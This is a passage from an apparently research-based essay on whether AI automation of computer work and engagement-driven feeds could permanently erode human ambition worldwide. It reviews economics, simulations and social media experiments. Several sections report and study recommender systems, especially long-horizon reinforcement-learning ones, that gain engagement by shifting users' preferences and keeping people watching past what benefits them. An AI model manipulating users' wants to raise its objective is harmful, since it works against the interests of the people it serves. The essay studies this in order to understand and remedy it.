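# Could automated remote work and engagement-driven media change what people want, worldwide?

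## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence does a growing share of the work that people do at computers, and software picks much of what they watch and read in their free time. Some writers on AI risk worry that these two trends could slowly make people stop wanting to do very much, in most countries at about the same time, and that they would never recover their ambition. Most other fears about AI concern machines that seize control or people who misuse them.

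Remote work is paid work that a person can do entirely through a computer. It is an obvious early target for automation because a program that can operate a computer doesn't need a body to do the job. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, as in the feeds of TikTok or YouTube. Companies commonly tune these systems for engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time and return visits. Motivation is readiness to spend effort on a goal. Agency is the ability to form one's own goals and act on them effectively. A person can be motivated without having much agency, as when a prisoner has many plans but little ability to carry them out.

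### The six steps

1. **Feeds change preferences.** Recommender systems that maximise engagement alter what people want, and not only what they click on, and the alteration lasts.
2. **Automation removes reasons for effort.** As AI takes over remote work, people lose the pay, standing and prospects that made it worth their while to learn difficult things and keep at them.
3. **Each strengthens the other.** People with less to do spend more time on feeds, and people who have come to prefer feeds make less effort to find or keep something else to do.
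4. **The effect reaches most of the world, in a similar direction.** It does not stay within a few countries or age groups, and it does not push some populations towards idleness and others towards ambition.
5. **Nothing corrects it.** Individuals, families, governments and rival companies all fail to turn the trend round in time.
6. **The outcome is bad and permanent.** It amounts to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. The permanence would come from lock-in, a state of society or set of values that people can no longer change.

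Each step can fail separately. Feeds might hold people's attention for hours a day without changing what they want. Automation might free people for harder projects of their own choosing. People might spend the extra free time on children, sport or gardening, in which case the third step fails even if the first two hold. Countries might diverge, or parents and legislators might react. Even if a population did become contented idlers, that might be permanent without being a catastrophe, or it might be catastrophic but end after two generations.

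If someone gives each of the six steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming all the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has a probability of about 26 per cent (0.8 to the sixth power). At 60 per cent a step, it is about 5 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, and the argument depends less on every step than they imply. The third step is the most dispensable, because feeds and automation might each do enough damage alone. Even if only the first two steps held, the result would be a serious social problem, though not an existential one.

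### Behaviour, belief and preference

A man who plays football with friends every Thursday evening might stop going one spring and watch short videos at home instead. At least three explanations would fit this change, though his friends might say that he has lost interest.

He may have stopped playing football because the pitch fee doubled, in which case he will return if it comes down. Or he may have read that football will ruin his weak knee. Then a belief has changed, and a doctor who tells him otherwise can undo it. A preference is what a person would choose given the same information and the same options, so his preference has changed only if the fee is the same, his knee is sound, he knows both of these things, and he would still rather watch the videos. If that change lasts, it is a preference shift.

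*Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) uses aspirin to make the same distinction. A man takes a tablet because he dislikes pain, but also because he believes that aspirin relieves pain and that the tablet is aspirin. If he lost either belief, he would not take it, though he would dislike pain as much as before. As a test, Bowles proposes that a new preference should still explain what a person does in situations unlike the one that produced it, whereas a response to an incentive should stop when the incentive stops. If the footballer still does not want to play while on holiday in a village with a free pitch, a willing team and no phone signal, that is some evidence of a changed preference.

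Much of the evidence people cite in this debate fails the test or has never been put to it. Screen time figures measure behaviour, and they would rise if videos got better, phones got cheaper or cinema tickets got more expensive, even if nobody's preferences had changed. Likewise, applications for office jobs may fall because people correctly believe the jobs are disappearing. Someone who stops looking for that reason may want work as much as ever.

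### Do tastes change at all?

Suppose the man stays away from football for a year because of the fee, and the fee then comes down. He is now slow and out of breath, he misjudges passes, and he no longer has much fun playing, so he prefers the videos. His taste may have changed, or he may have the same taste but get less out of playing because he is out of practice. Economists have argued over such cases for decades, and the first step of the argument depends partly on which explanation is right.

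In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are stable over time and much the same for everyone. They held that when behaviour changes, economists should keep looking for changes in prices or incomes, including well-hidden ones, rather than conclude that tastes have changed.

Their main device is "consumption capital". On their account, people want things they produce for themselves out of market goods, time and skill, rather than the goods themselves. A music listener, for example, has a fixed utility function U(M, Z), where M is the appreciation of music and Z is everything else. Appreciation depends on the time spent listening, t, and on a stock of musical skill, S, so that M = M(t, S). The stock in any period depends on education and on how much appreciation the listener produced in earlier periods. Listening today therefore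 makes an hour of listening more rewarding next year. The "shadow price" of appreciation, which is the time and other resources the listener needs to produce one more unit of it, falls with practice, so the listener consumes more of it. The listener's taste for music appears to grow, although U stays the same.

Heroin works the other way round in Stigler and Becker's account. A user takes the drug to produce "euphoria", but each episode runs down the stock of capital that makes the next one possible, so euphoria becomes more expensive. If the user's demand for euphoria hardly falls as its price rises (inelastic demand), the user takes more and more heroin and gets less and less euphoria. The same reasoning would cover a viewer who needs an hour of videos for the amusement that twenty minutes used to give. It also implies that users who foresee the consequences accurately and take the drug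 anyway are better off than they would be if somebody stopped them.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising, the closest thing in their 1977 paper to a modern feed, in a similar way. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertisers create new wants. Stigler and Becker replied that an advertisement changes what consumers believe, rightly or wrongly, about how much prestige, health or pleasure they will get from a product. This lowers the perceived price of the prestige, so consumers buy more of the product even though their tastes have not changed.

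After a permanent change in their surroundings, young people usually change their habits more than older people do. Stigler and Becker argued that this is because older people have already invested in skills suited to the old conditions and have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones. So if teenagers take to feeds faster than their grandparents do, that alone does not show that feeds have changed teenagers' tastes.

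Probably nobody could refute Stigler and Becker's thesis with data on choices alone, because whatever a person starts or stops doing, an economist can suppose that some unobserved stock of capital has grown or shrunk. Stigler and Becker acknowledged that the thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and asked readers to judge it by how much it explained.

Bowles, by contrast, reviewed work from psychology, anthropology and experimental economics and concluded that markets, firms and other institutions do shape what people want. He counts values, habits, addictions and ways of seeing a situation as preferences, and he thinks people acquire most of them without choosing to, much as they acquire an accent. People can come to like something simply by encountering it often.

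Some of his best evidence concerns work. The sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues surveyed employed men in the United States, Japan and Poland, and found that those who directed their own work also valued self-direction in their leisure and in how they brought up their children. Independent-minded men may also look for independent jobs. Kohn's group did find this in related studies that followed people over time, but the job still affected the person. Robert Karasek used Swedish data from 1968 to 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive became more passive in their leisure and in politics, and the finding was significant in eight of the nine groups he examined. This bears directly on the second step, but Karasek studied people whose jobs had changed, and people with no job may respond differently.

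Bowles also offers a model of how a preference can spread even though it does its holders no good. Let p be the share of a population with some trait, say a liking for passive evenings. People copy a trait partly because it pays and partly because it is common. The shares stop moving when

ασ(p − k) / (1 − α) = b(y) − b(x)

where b(x) is the payoff to people with the trait, b(y) the payoff to people with its rival, α the weight of conformism, σ its strength, and k the share at which conformism favours neither side. When p is above k the left side is positive, so the rival trait pays better and yet does not gain ground. A liking that leaves people worse off can thus persist because so many others have it, which is some help to the fifth step. The model is less helpful to the fourth. In the case that Bowles illustrates, the population settles at a mixture, and if the trait spreads beyond that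 point its poor payoff pushes it back.

Other parts of his review count against the argument. Bowles reports studies in which personal contact did far more than advertising to make people switch brands. He also cites William Labov's research in Philadelphia, where people picked up their way of speaking from friends and rivals, not from radio announcers. If tastes spread in the same way, what people see on a screen may influence them only weakly. It is hard to say how far these findings apply to feeds, because a feed can put a friend's post next to a stranger's video. Bowles also concedes that few of the effects he lists have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic. The argument's first step requires that choices persist after the setting that influenced them has gone. Bowles suggests this might happen with market settings, but says he knows of no evidence that it does.

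Payments for vaccination offer a more recent test. Sethi, in *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences*, notes that small cash payments raised vaccination rates in Sweden, while a randomised trial in the United States found that incentives had negative effects among people who were hesitant about the vaccine. If a payment merely lowered the price of vaccination, it should never put anyone off. A defender of fixed tastes can reply that the offer made people suspicious, because they wondered why anyone would pay them to take something safe. That may well be right, in which case the payment changed people's beliefs about the vaccine rather than their motives. The two are hard to separate even in a controlled trial.

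This dispute matters less to the six steps than one might expect. The lapsed footballer has the same pitch, fee, free evening and knowledge as before, but now chooses differently. If that lasts, it is a preference shift, whether one attributes it to a new taste or to lost fitness. The difference matters more for the fifth step. A person who has lost skill but still cares about the game has a reason to train, and a season's practice may restore the old choice. If he no longer cares, someone or something else would have to give him a reason.

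### Where the idea came from

The oldest part of the idea is the superstimulus, an artificial object that triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything in the environment where it evolved. Sweets do this to an appetite that once led people to ripe fruit. By 2007, after several players had died during marathon sessions of online games, people were adding an economic mechanism to the idea. A company whose game is slightly more absorbing than its rivals can take many of their customers, so competition keeps making games more absorbing even after they start to harm players.

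Around 2018 Alexey Turchin and a co-author extended the worry from individuals to civilisation. They wrote about "wireheading", the artificial stimulation of the brain's reward system, in which they included drugs, electrodes, games and social networks. They were also early to link it to automation, expecting that people without jobs who lived on a basic income would turn to easy rewards. They thought it very unlikely that wireheading could cause extinction directly, and more plausible that it could contribute to a wider decline.

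*Are social media algorithms an existential risk?* (Grimes, 2020) is a post prompted by the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. It includes a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, under which a catastrophe that kills no one can still be existential if it permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. One commenter, who had not seen the film, doubted that social media met this definition.

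Two years later, a series on the forum LessWrong shifted the focus from individual users to the bonds between them. Its last part, *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 6/6*, appeared as Elon Musk was acquiring Twitter, and called for most social media to be destroyed or drastically reformed. The series treats behaviour modification as a greater danger than job loss. The harm it describes is mainly the loss of social cohesion, and it hardly discusses weak motivation.

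Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, come nearest to the combined claim. The term describes humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without a sudden takeover. They added the account of how losses in one of these areas lead to losses in the others. They observe that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, and that people have less reason to build skills they expect machines to take over. They also warn of superstimuli that could turn people into "passive consumers of culture". But their argument does not require anyone's wants to change, since people in their scenario could remain as ambitious as ever and find that nothing they do has any effect.

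Few texts argue the combined claim in full. Turchin discusses idleness and easy pleasure but connects them only in a short passage. The LessWrong series covers feeds but has little about work, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss both but focus mainly on power. Much of the case therefore has to come from research done for other purposes: experiments on social media users, economists' studies of how people spend their free time, psychologists' studies of unemployment, and philosophers' work on when a change in values is a loss.

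## How engagement-maximising feeds could change preferences

When the lapsed footballer opens a video app, a recommender system picks a clip for him from many millions. It first narrows the catalogue to perhaps a few hundred candidates, such as recent clips on subjects he has watched before. A prediction model then estimates his response to each one, such as how likely he is to click on it or how many seconds he would watch. The system ranks the candidates by these estimates and shows him the top one. The app records whether he watches to the end or swipes away. Later the company retrains the model on everyone's records, so the next day's estimates take his response into account.

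The model can recommend football clips to a viewer without understanding football. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes an older method, collaborative filtering, in which the system works out how closely every other user's history resembles the viewer's. It then averages their ratings of a clip, giving more weight to the users most like him. If people with similar histories watched a clip about goalkeepers to the end, he will probably see it too. The method works badly for newcomers, who have no history to compare. Newer systems feed details of the viewer and the clip into a neural network, which estimates the probability of a click. Models can be retrained almost continuously. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that learns from views,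 clicks, watch time and sales as the data arrive.

A feed's records of a user depend on what it has already shown them. If it has shown a man only football for a month, it has plenty of data on his taste for football but none on his taste for cookery. Engineers therefore make the system show some clips whose appeal to him is uncertain ("exploration") and choose the rest using the data it already has ("exploitation"). But if the month of football also made him keener on football, the system was changing his taste while measuring it.

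### The next click and the next six months

The company also has to decide how far ahead the system should look. A "myopic" system shows whichever clip is most likely to get a click now. A long-horizon system instead maximises a total over many visits,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is engagement on this visit, r₁ engagement on the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later visits count. Engineers usually build such systems with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a high total. Sparr compares this to the video game Pac-Man, where a power pellet is worth few points itself but lets the player eat the ghosts, which are worth many. Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, according to Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts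 in Recommender Systems*, but interest in the long-horizon kind has grown quickly, with YouTube and Meta among those leading the work.

Suppose today's clip affects what the viewer will like next week. In the long-horizon total, r₁ and every later term then depend on today's choice, so a clip that gets fewer clicks now can still raise the total if it makes the viewer easier to please. A myopic system's objective has no later terms, so showing such a clip only lowers its score. Therefore, only the long-horizon system has a direct incentive to change the viewer. "Incentive" here means only that versions of the system that change the viewer score higher in training, and the training process keeps them.

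Suppose a feed shows a viewer one clip per visit, about either gardening or celebrity feuds. At first she clicks on 50 per cent of gardening clips and 40 per cent of feud clips. Each feud clip she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next one by 5 percentage points, up to a maximum of 80 per cent. Her chance of clicking on a gardening clip stays at 50 per cent.

The myopic system shows gardening because it has a 50% chance of a click, compared with 40% for feuds. The viewer's preferences don't change, so the system keeps showing gardening, for an expected 5 clicks over ten visits. Showing feuds from the start yields an expected 0.40 clicks on the first visit, 0.45 on the second and 6.2 over all ten. The expected total catches up with the myopic system's after five visits and is higher from then on. Over a hundred visits, it is about 78 clicks, compared with 50 for the myopic system.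 With no fixed end date, the long-horizon system does better with feuds if γ, the value of a click on the next visit relative to one today, is above about 0.68. After repeatedly being shown feuds, the viewer chooses them over gardening when she can have either. This is a preference shift if it lasts and isn't simply the result of her learning something new about feud clips.

A myopic system can produce the same shift by accident. If she had started at 51 per cent for feuds, it would have shown her feuds from the start, and she would have reached the ceiling after six clips. Exploration can also cause the shift, since three feud clips shown to test her interest would take her from 40 to 55 per cent. The myopic system would then show her only feuds, except in further tests.

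Companies can also unintentionally restore the incentive to change preferences. Suppose a company tests two myopic systems, each optimising only for the next click, on a million viewers each for six months, then keeps the one with more total use. This selection favours a system that happened to make its viewers keener to watch, even though neither was designed to do so.

### Russell's claim and the objection to it

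In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell claimed that social media algorithms already change people's preferences. He argued that algorithms get the most clicks by making users more predictable, rather than by finding what they like. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so on his account the algorithms push users towards extremes, and he listed a resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Russell describes algorithms that maximise "click-through", but his reasoning applies only to systems that count future clicks.

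In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Freitas-Groff (posting as zdgroff) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences to make them more predictable, but doubted that systems at the time did. Making a person more predictable is hard, and Freitas-Groff expected that, with the algorithms of 2021, any gain from doing so would be lost in noise and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already liked. Freitas-Groff also noted that someone who discovers a YouTube channel will click on its later videos, so an algorithm can gain clicks by recommending the channel even if the viewer's tastes haven't changed.

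The objection looks strong when the gardening example uses smaller numbers. If each feud clip raises the viewer's interest by a tenth of a percentage point instead of five points, a feed of feuds falls about 5 clicks behind over the first hundred visits and does not catch up until about the two-hundredth. Over two hundred visits, chance will typically move one viewer's total by about 7 clicks in either direction. A system that found a third topic she already clicked on 60 per cent of the time would gain 20 clicks over the same period, starting immediately.

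The objection's point about noise is the weaker one, because noise averages out over a large platform's millions of viewers. The point about better matches is more persuasive, but it depends on there being better matches still to find. A system can also both find better matches and change what viewers want. Once it has found the topics a viewer likes best, changing the viewer's preferences may be one of the few ways left to get more clicks.

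People who replied to the post offered a simpler explanation of why users see extreme content. People click on extreme political videos, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows more of them, and viewers become more extreme as a by-product. One commenter proposed testing between the two explanations by giving the algorithm a choice between an item people are likely to click and one they are less likely to click but that makes those who do click more polarised. The algorithm faces this choice on the first visit in the gardening example, where only the long-horizon system picks feuds. The commenter did not know whether anyone could run such a test on a real platform.

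Freitas-Groff suggested a different experiment, in which one group uses a recommender and another does not. Researchers would then put both groups in the same setting and see whether the first had become more predictable. Freitas-Groff noted that this would not show whether the recommender had changed people's preferences or given them new information. It also would not distinguish Russell's explanation from the by-product explanation, since both predict a change in the group that used the recommender.

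The most concrete evidence in the discussion was a paper in which Facebook researchers used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. Their use of this method suggested that they were optimising at least partly for results beyond the next click. But the commenter who found the paper could not tell whether Facebook needed to do this, or whether optimising only for the next click would have worked as well.

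### Drift without an incentive

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) worked out the by-product explanation mathematically in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*. They study a "contextual bandit", a common type of algorithm that learns by trial which items suit which users. The algorithm treats each user's preferences as fixed, but in their model preferences move towards whatever the algorithm recommends.

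Under some conditions, the algorithm still learns what the population likes. The outcome depends heavily on how the algorithm balances exploration and exploitation. Algorithms that exploit more can polarise users, because an early guess about someone's taste leads to more recommendations of the same kind, which help make the guess true. Lankireddy and colleagues also review a model by Kalimeris and others in which recommendations raise engagement while users' preferences become less diverse.

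The first step of the argument hardly depends on whether feeds change people through an incentive or through drift. The distinction matters more for remedies, because making all of a company's systems myopic would remove the direct incentive but leave the drift. It also matters for the fourth step, which needs most of the world to change in a similar direction. A system with an incentive would move everyone towards whichever preferences bring the most engagement, whereas drift can move different users further in whatever direction they, or the algorithm's early guesses, were already heading. If gardeners became more devoted to gardening and quarrelsome people became more quarrelsome, it is not obvious that people would have lost their motivation.

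### A simulation of the long-horizon system

Carroll and colleagues used a simulation to study how the incentive operates, because nobody can directly observe a real user's preferences, only their choices.

Each simulated user's preferences at time t are a direction on a circle, u, and each item of content is a direction too, x. The value of an item to the user is the product uᵀx, which is highest when the two directions match. At each of ten steps the recommender offers a "slate", or selection of items, and the user picks item x with a probability proportional to

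(share of x in the slate) × exp(β uᵀx)

where β measures how consistently the user picks what they prefer. If a user has an equal choice between an item that matches perfectly (uᵀx = 1) and one at right angles to their preferences (uᵀx = 0), they take the matching one 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 98 per cent of the time when β is 4. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on where the user is on the circle, with one peak of 1 at 80 degrees and another of 4 at 270 degrees. All users started near 130 degrees. This builds Russell's idea into the simulation, because people with some preferences are much more predictable than people with others, and a recommender can get more engagement from them.

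Carroll and colleagues model preference change with a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Under this rule, users predict what the feed will offer based on the slates they have seen. They then shift their preferences towards ones that such a feed would satisfy, but only partly, because they also give weight to what they like now. For example, someone who expects to see only celebrity feuds has some reason to learn to enjoy them.

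A long-horizon recommender trained in this world moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one small region of the circle. A myopic recommender trained in the same world had a similar but much weaker effect. With a random feed, preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

Carroll and colleagues then valued the items users had chosen in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by the preferences they started with, and by those they would have developed with a random feed.

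| System | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system clearly scores highest of the three on the usual measure, engagement under users' current preferences. But what its users watched had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences.

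The last row shows the remedy that Carroll and colleagues propose. They count two outcomes as "safe shifts", no change in preferences and the change that a random feed would produce, and they penalise a system for departing from these. In practice the system maximises the sum of the three measures. The random feed is a rough stand-in for how people would change without a recommender, and Carroll and colleagues accept that both baselines will wrongly penalise some harmless changes. Whether a given shift is harmful is partly a philosophical question. With the penalty, engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of almost 30 per cent, to below what the myopic system achieved. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

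A real company would also have to estimate preferences from behaviour. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories to infer what a user probably preferred next from the slates they saw and the items they picked. Before releasing a new recommender, a company could run the network forward to forecast how the recommender would affect its users. The network's estimates were nearly as good as those of a calculation that used the true rules. A penalised system trained only on the network's simulated users scored 15.52 on the sum of the three measures, and an unpenalised one scored 3.36.

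None of this shows that real feeds work this way. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that this won't be true of every real setting. Their method also needs a formula linking preferences to choices, which nobody has for real people, although it still performed well when the formula was somewhat wrong. The model is also limited as evidence for the argument about motivation, because its simulated users pick an item at every step and can never stop watching. It therefore covers changes in what people like to watch but not in how much they want to do anything else.

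### Long sessions with little benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users who can leave a platform but don't always do so when they would like to. It compares them to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps without meaning to. The host sees the nearly empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves crisps, and refills it. A platform that judges what people want from what they watch can make the same mistake, even if its owners care only about making users happy.

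Each user in the model has two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2". Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness". If it does, the user carries on without thinking; otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 values an item at v on average, and gives up W by not spending the time elsewhere. After each item, system 2 still has an appetite for more with probability q.

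A visit then has two parts. In the first, the user still benefits from the content. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one brings a net gain of v − W. In the second part system 2 has had enough, but system 1 keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. So

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

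If the expected benefit is below zero, system 2 foresees this and the user never opens the app. With W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions grow by half while the user's benefit falls to nothing. If the platform goes slightly further, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement is maximised at a setting where the user gains nothing. The company sees engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly leaves, which fits the familiar case of a heavy user announcing that they are deleting their account.

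Moreishness can benefit users, because content that grips people is often more enjoyable too. Suppose that v = 1.5 + 0.5p. The user's benefit then rises from 2.5 at p = 0 to about 2.8 at p = 0.37, after which it falls. It reaches zero at a p of about 0.82, where sessions are longest at 9.5 items. A company that looks only at session length can't tell whether raising p would help or harm the user.

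Preferences stay fixed in this model, yet people can still watch more than they want to, which is another reason to doubt screen time as evidence for the first step of the argument. Someone who watches for two hours and regrets it wanted to stop after one, and will want to stop after one tomorrow. A population in the model could therefore spend half its free time on feeds without its ambitions changing, and would mostly need help acting on them. Kleinberg and colleagues say that moreishness leaves out a central part of addiction, in which past use changes how much a person gets from later use. People in the model also never keep using an app that makes them worse off overall, but this assumes they correctly predict how a visit will go.

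Long-horizon systems look slightly better because they count next month's use, which they lose when a viewer quits in disgust. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents a simulator built to help platforms and regulators reduce addictive use, and finds that users tire mainly because the content is too similar. It adds that a company could use the same knowledge to schedule clips so that adults keep coming back without burning out. Under such a long-horizon system, they would binge less, though they might watch just as much over a year.

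### Videos made for one viewer

Until recently, feeds could only choose among existing videos. *NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for personalised video advertising, contrasts ordinary systems, which pick the video with the highest expected value for a given user from a finite pool, with generative systems, which search for the best video among all those they could make. Because a generative system's options include every video in the pool and many others, the best one is at least as good for the advertiser, if the system can find it.

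The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy thinks a company could adjust generated videos directly to increase engagement, or even the dilation of the viewer's pupils, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*. TikTok currently has to attract people who guess what viewers will like and make it at some expense, then work out who wants to see the result.

In *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated* (2025), a position paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues warn that media generated for each viewer in real time could create "digital heroin". Their main concern is speed. A human creator may take days to respond to what an audience liked, but Khraishi and colleagues expect generative models to respond within seconds, while the viewer is still watching. If companies use such models to maximise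 engagement, they predict compulsive use on an unprecedented scale, with adolescents most at risk. They want governments to control these products much like addictive substances, especially for minors. They base their forecast on clinical observations of social media addiction and neuroscientific work on dopamine, not on measurements of the new media's effects.

Kuaishou, a platform with over 400 million daily users, already runs a slower version in its advertising. According to Cheng and colleagues, its system gives every video two sets of codes, one for content and one for style. One model uses a person's history to predict the codes of videos that would suit them. A second model turns these codes into a shot-by-shot script, and AI agents then produce the pictures, sound and effects. In one example, the system makes an advertisement to suit a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in baby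 care and good-value shopping. The system is trained mainly to increase user feedback such as clicks, likes and purchases, both actual and predicted, with video quality and fit with the user's interests as constraints.

This still falls short of what Khraishi and colleagues fear. Kuaishou's system is too slow to make a video while the user waits, so it makes and stores videos in the background. If the right one isn't ready, it shows the closest match and queues the missing one to be made. In a live test, the whole system raised advertising revenue by 1.87 per cent over Kuaishou's strong existing recommender. Nearly half of that gain came from the improved codes, before the system had generated any video, so generation added only about one percentage point. That is worth a lot of money to a large company, but it doesn't suggest that viewers found the advertisements hard to resist. The results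 may differ for entertainment videos, because people open the app for entertainment, not advertisements.

AI systems' ability to generate content may not strengthen the incentive to change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some preferences are more profitable than others: there may be more content for them, or they may be stronger and so bring more engagement. The first reason disappears if a system can make a good video on any subject, because it can then serve a viewer with an obscure interest without steering her towards football. The second reason remains, because someone mildly interested in everything will still watch less than someone obsessed with one thing. Freitas-Groff's objection also becomes stronger for a while, since systems gain more from giving people what they already like.

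The model of inconsistent preferences gives more cause for concern. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a host serving crisps. They remark that it would stretch the comparison to imagine the host engineering crisps so that guests eat as many as possible, but that platforms come close to this by choosing from a vast amount of content. Generating content comes closer still, since a company no longer has to wait for somebody to invent a more compelling clip.

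Xu and colleagues also describe "progressive storytelling", which is closer to deliberate persuasion. A system would show one user a series of advertisements, revising its plan in response to the user's reactions. The first might establish a need, later ones would show what the product can do, and the last would press for a purchase. Xu and colleagues have so far demonstrated only parts of this, in some cases on simulated users. Stigler and Becker would presumably say that such a campaign changes beliefs about the product but not tastes.

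Early evidence of demand for AI-generated feeds is mixed. OpenAI launched Sora, an app for sharing AI-generated clips, in September 2025, hoping to win some of the attention and perhaps the advertising money that go to TikTok and YouTube (Michigan Public, *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora*, 2026). It reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January downloads had fallen 45 per cent (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026), and in March OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Meta was meanwhile testing a separate app for Vibes, its own feed of AI-generated videos, and told reporters that interest was growing but gave no usage figures (Kumari, *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*, 2026). Sora's decline and closure are evidence that AI-generated video is not irresistible in itself. They are weaker evidence about the "digital heroin"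 forecast, because Sora users shared clips they had made, while the forecast concerns videos that a system generates for one viewer and adjusts while that person watches.

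## What experiments on social media users have found

People who spend four hours a day on social media may differ from other people in ways the apps did not cause, such as having duller jobs or fewer friends nearby. To isolate the effect of a feed, researchers randomly choose some users, remove or alter their feeds, and leave everyone else's alone. If the two groups then behave differently, the feed is probably the reason. Several of these experiments are large and careful, but few measured preferences, so most of their results are only indirect evidence about the first step of the argument.

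### Giving up Facebook for a month

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised experiment in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their overall online activity fell, and they watched more television alone and spent more time with family and friends. They also knew less about the news, became less politically polarised and reported slightly higher well-being.

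This mildly supports the idea that feeds crowd out other things, including time with other people. But Facebook had also crowded out television, which takes no more effort than a feed. If the lapsed footballer lost his phone for a month, he might spend Thursday evenings watching films instead of playing football.

After four weeks off Facebook, participants used it much less than people who had not taken the break. The time away had evidently weakened either their habit of using it or their desire to.

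### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song set out to measure how much of people's social media use comes from habit and weak self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants, chosen at random, could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Some, chosen in a separate random draw, received a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. In most cases they could not override these limits immediately.

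The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the paid group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes less in the next three weeks. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that using an app today increases demand for it tomorrow. It resembles a change in preferences, because the groups chose differently even though both had the same apps and neither was now being paid. However, about four-fifths of the effect had gone within six weeks.

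Participants understood their habits well enough to predict quite accurately how much they would use the apps after the payments ended, but they hardly acted on this knowledge. Those expecting the payments had a reason to cut down in advance, since a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. They cut down by only 12 per cent as much as the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of habit. Stigler and Becker's defence of far-sighted addicts therefore doesn't carry over easily to social media.

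The time limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Participants received no payment for setting limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 for three more weeks with the tool. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for it, because they could limit their use without it.

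These results fit Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the guest who eats more crisps than he means to. They also roughly fit the model's assumption that people know how a session will go, since the control group underestimated its future use by only about 4 per cent.

Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate that use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent, if people had no self-control problems. This is larger than the effect of the limits alone because using less on one day weakens the habit on the next. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

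People would have preferred to spend almost a third of their time on these apps doing something else. For that third, the feeds had changed what people did but, even after years of exposure, not what they wanted. The remaining two-thirds is harder to interpret. About 42 per cent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. Some of them may always have liked using their phones that much, while others may have come to like it through use. The experiment measured self-control, so it can't distinguish people whose preferences had adapted completely to the feed from people who had always been satisfied.

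The estimates also come from an unusual group, people who had chosen to join a study of screen time, and an unusual period, the start of the pandemic. The researchers helped participants set limits that matched their own ideals, which probably made the limits more effective than a setting users have to find in a menu. However, adjusting the sample to resemble American adults more closely increases the estimated effect of poor self-control.

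### Well-being and concentration

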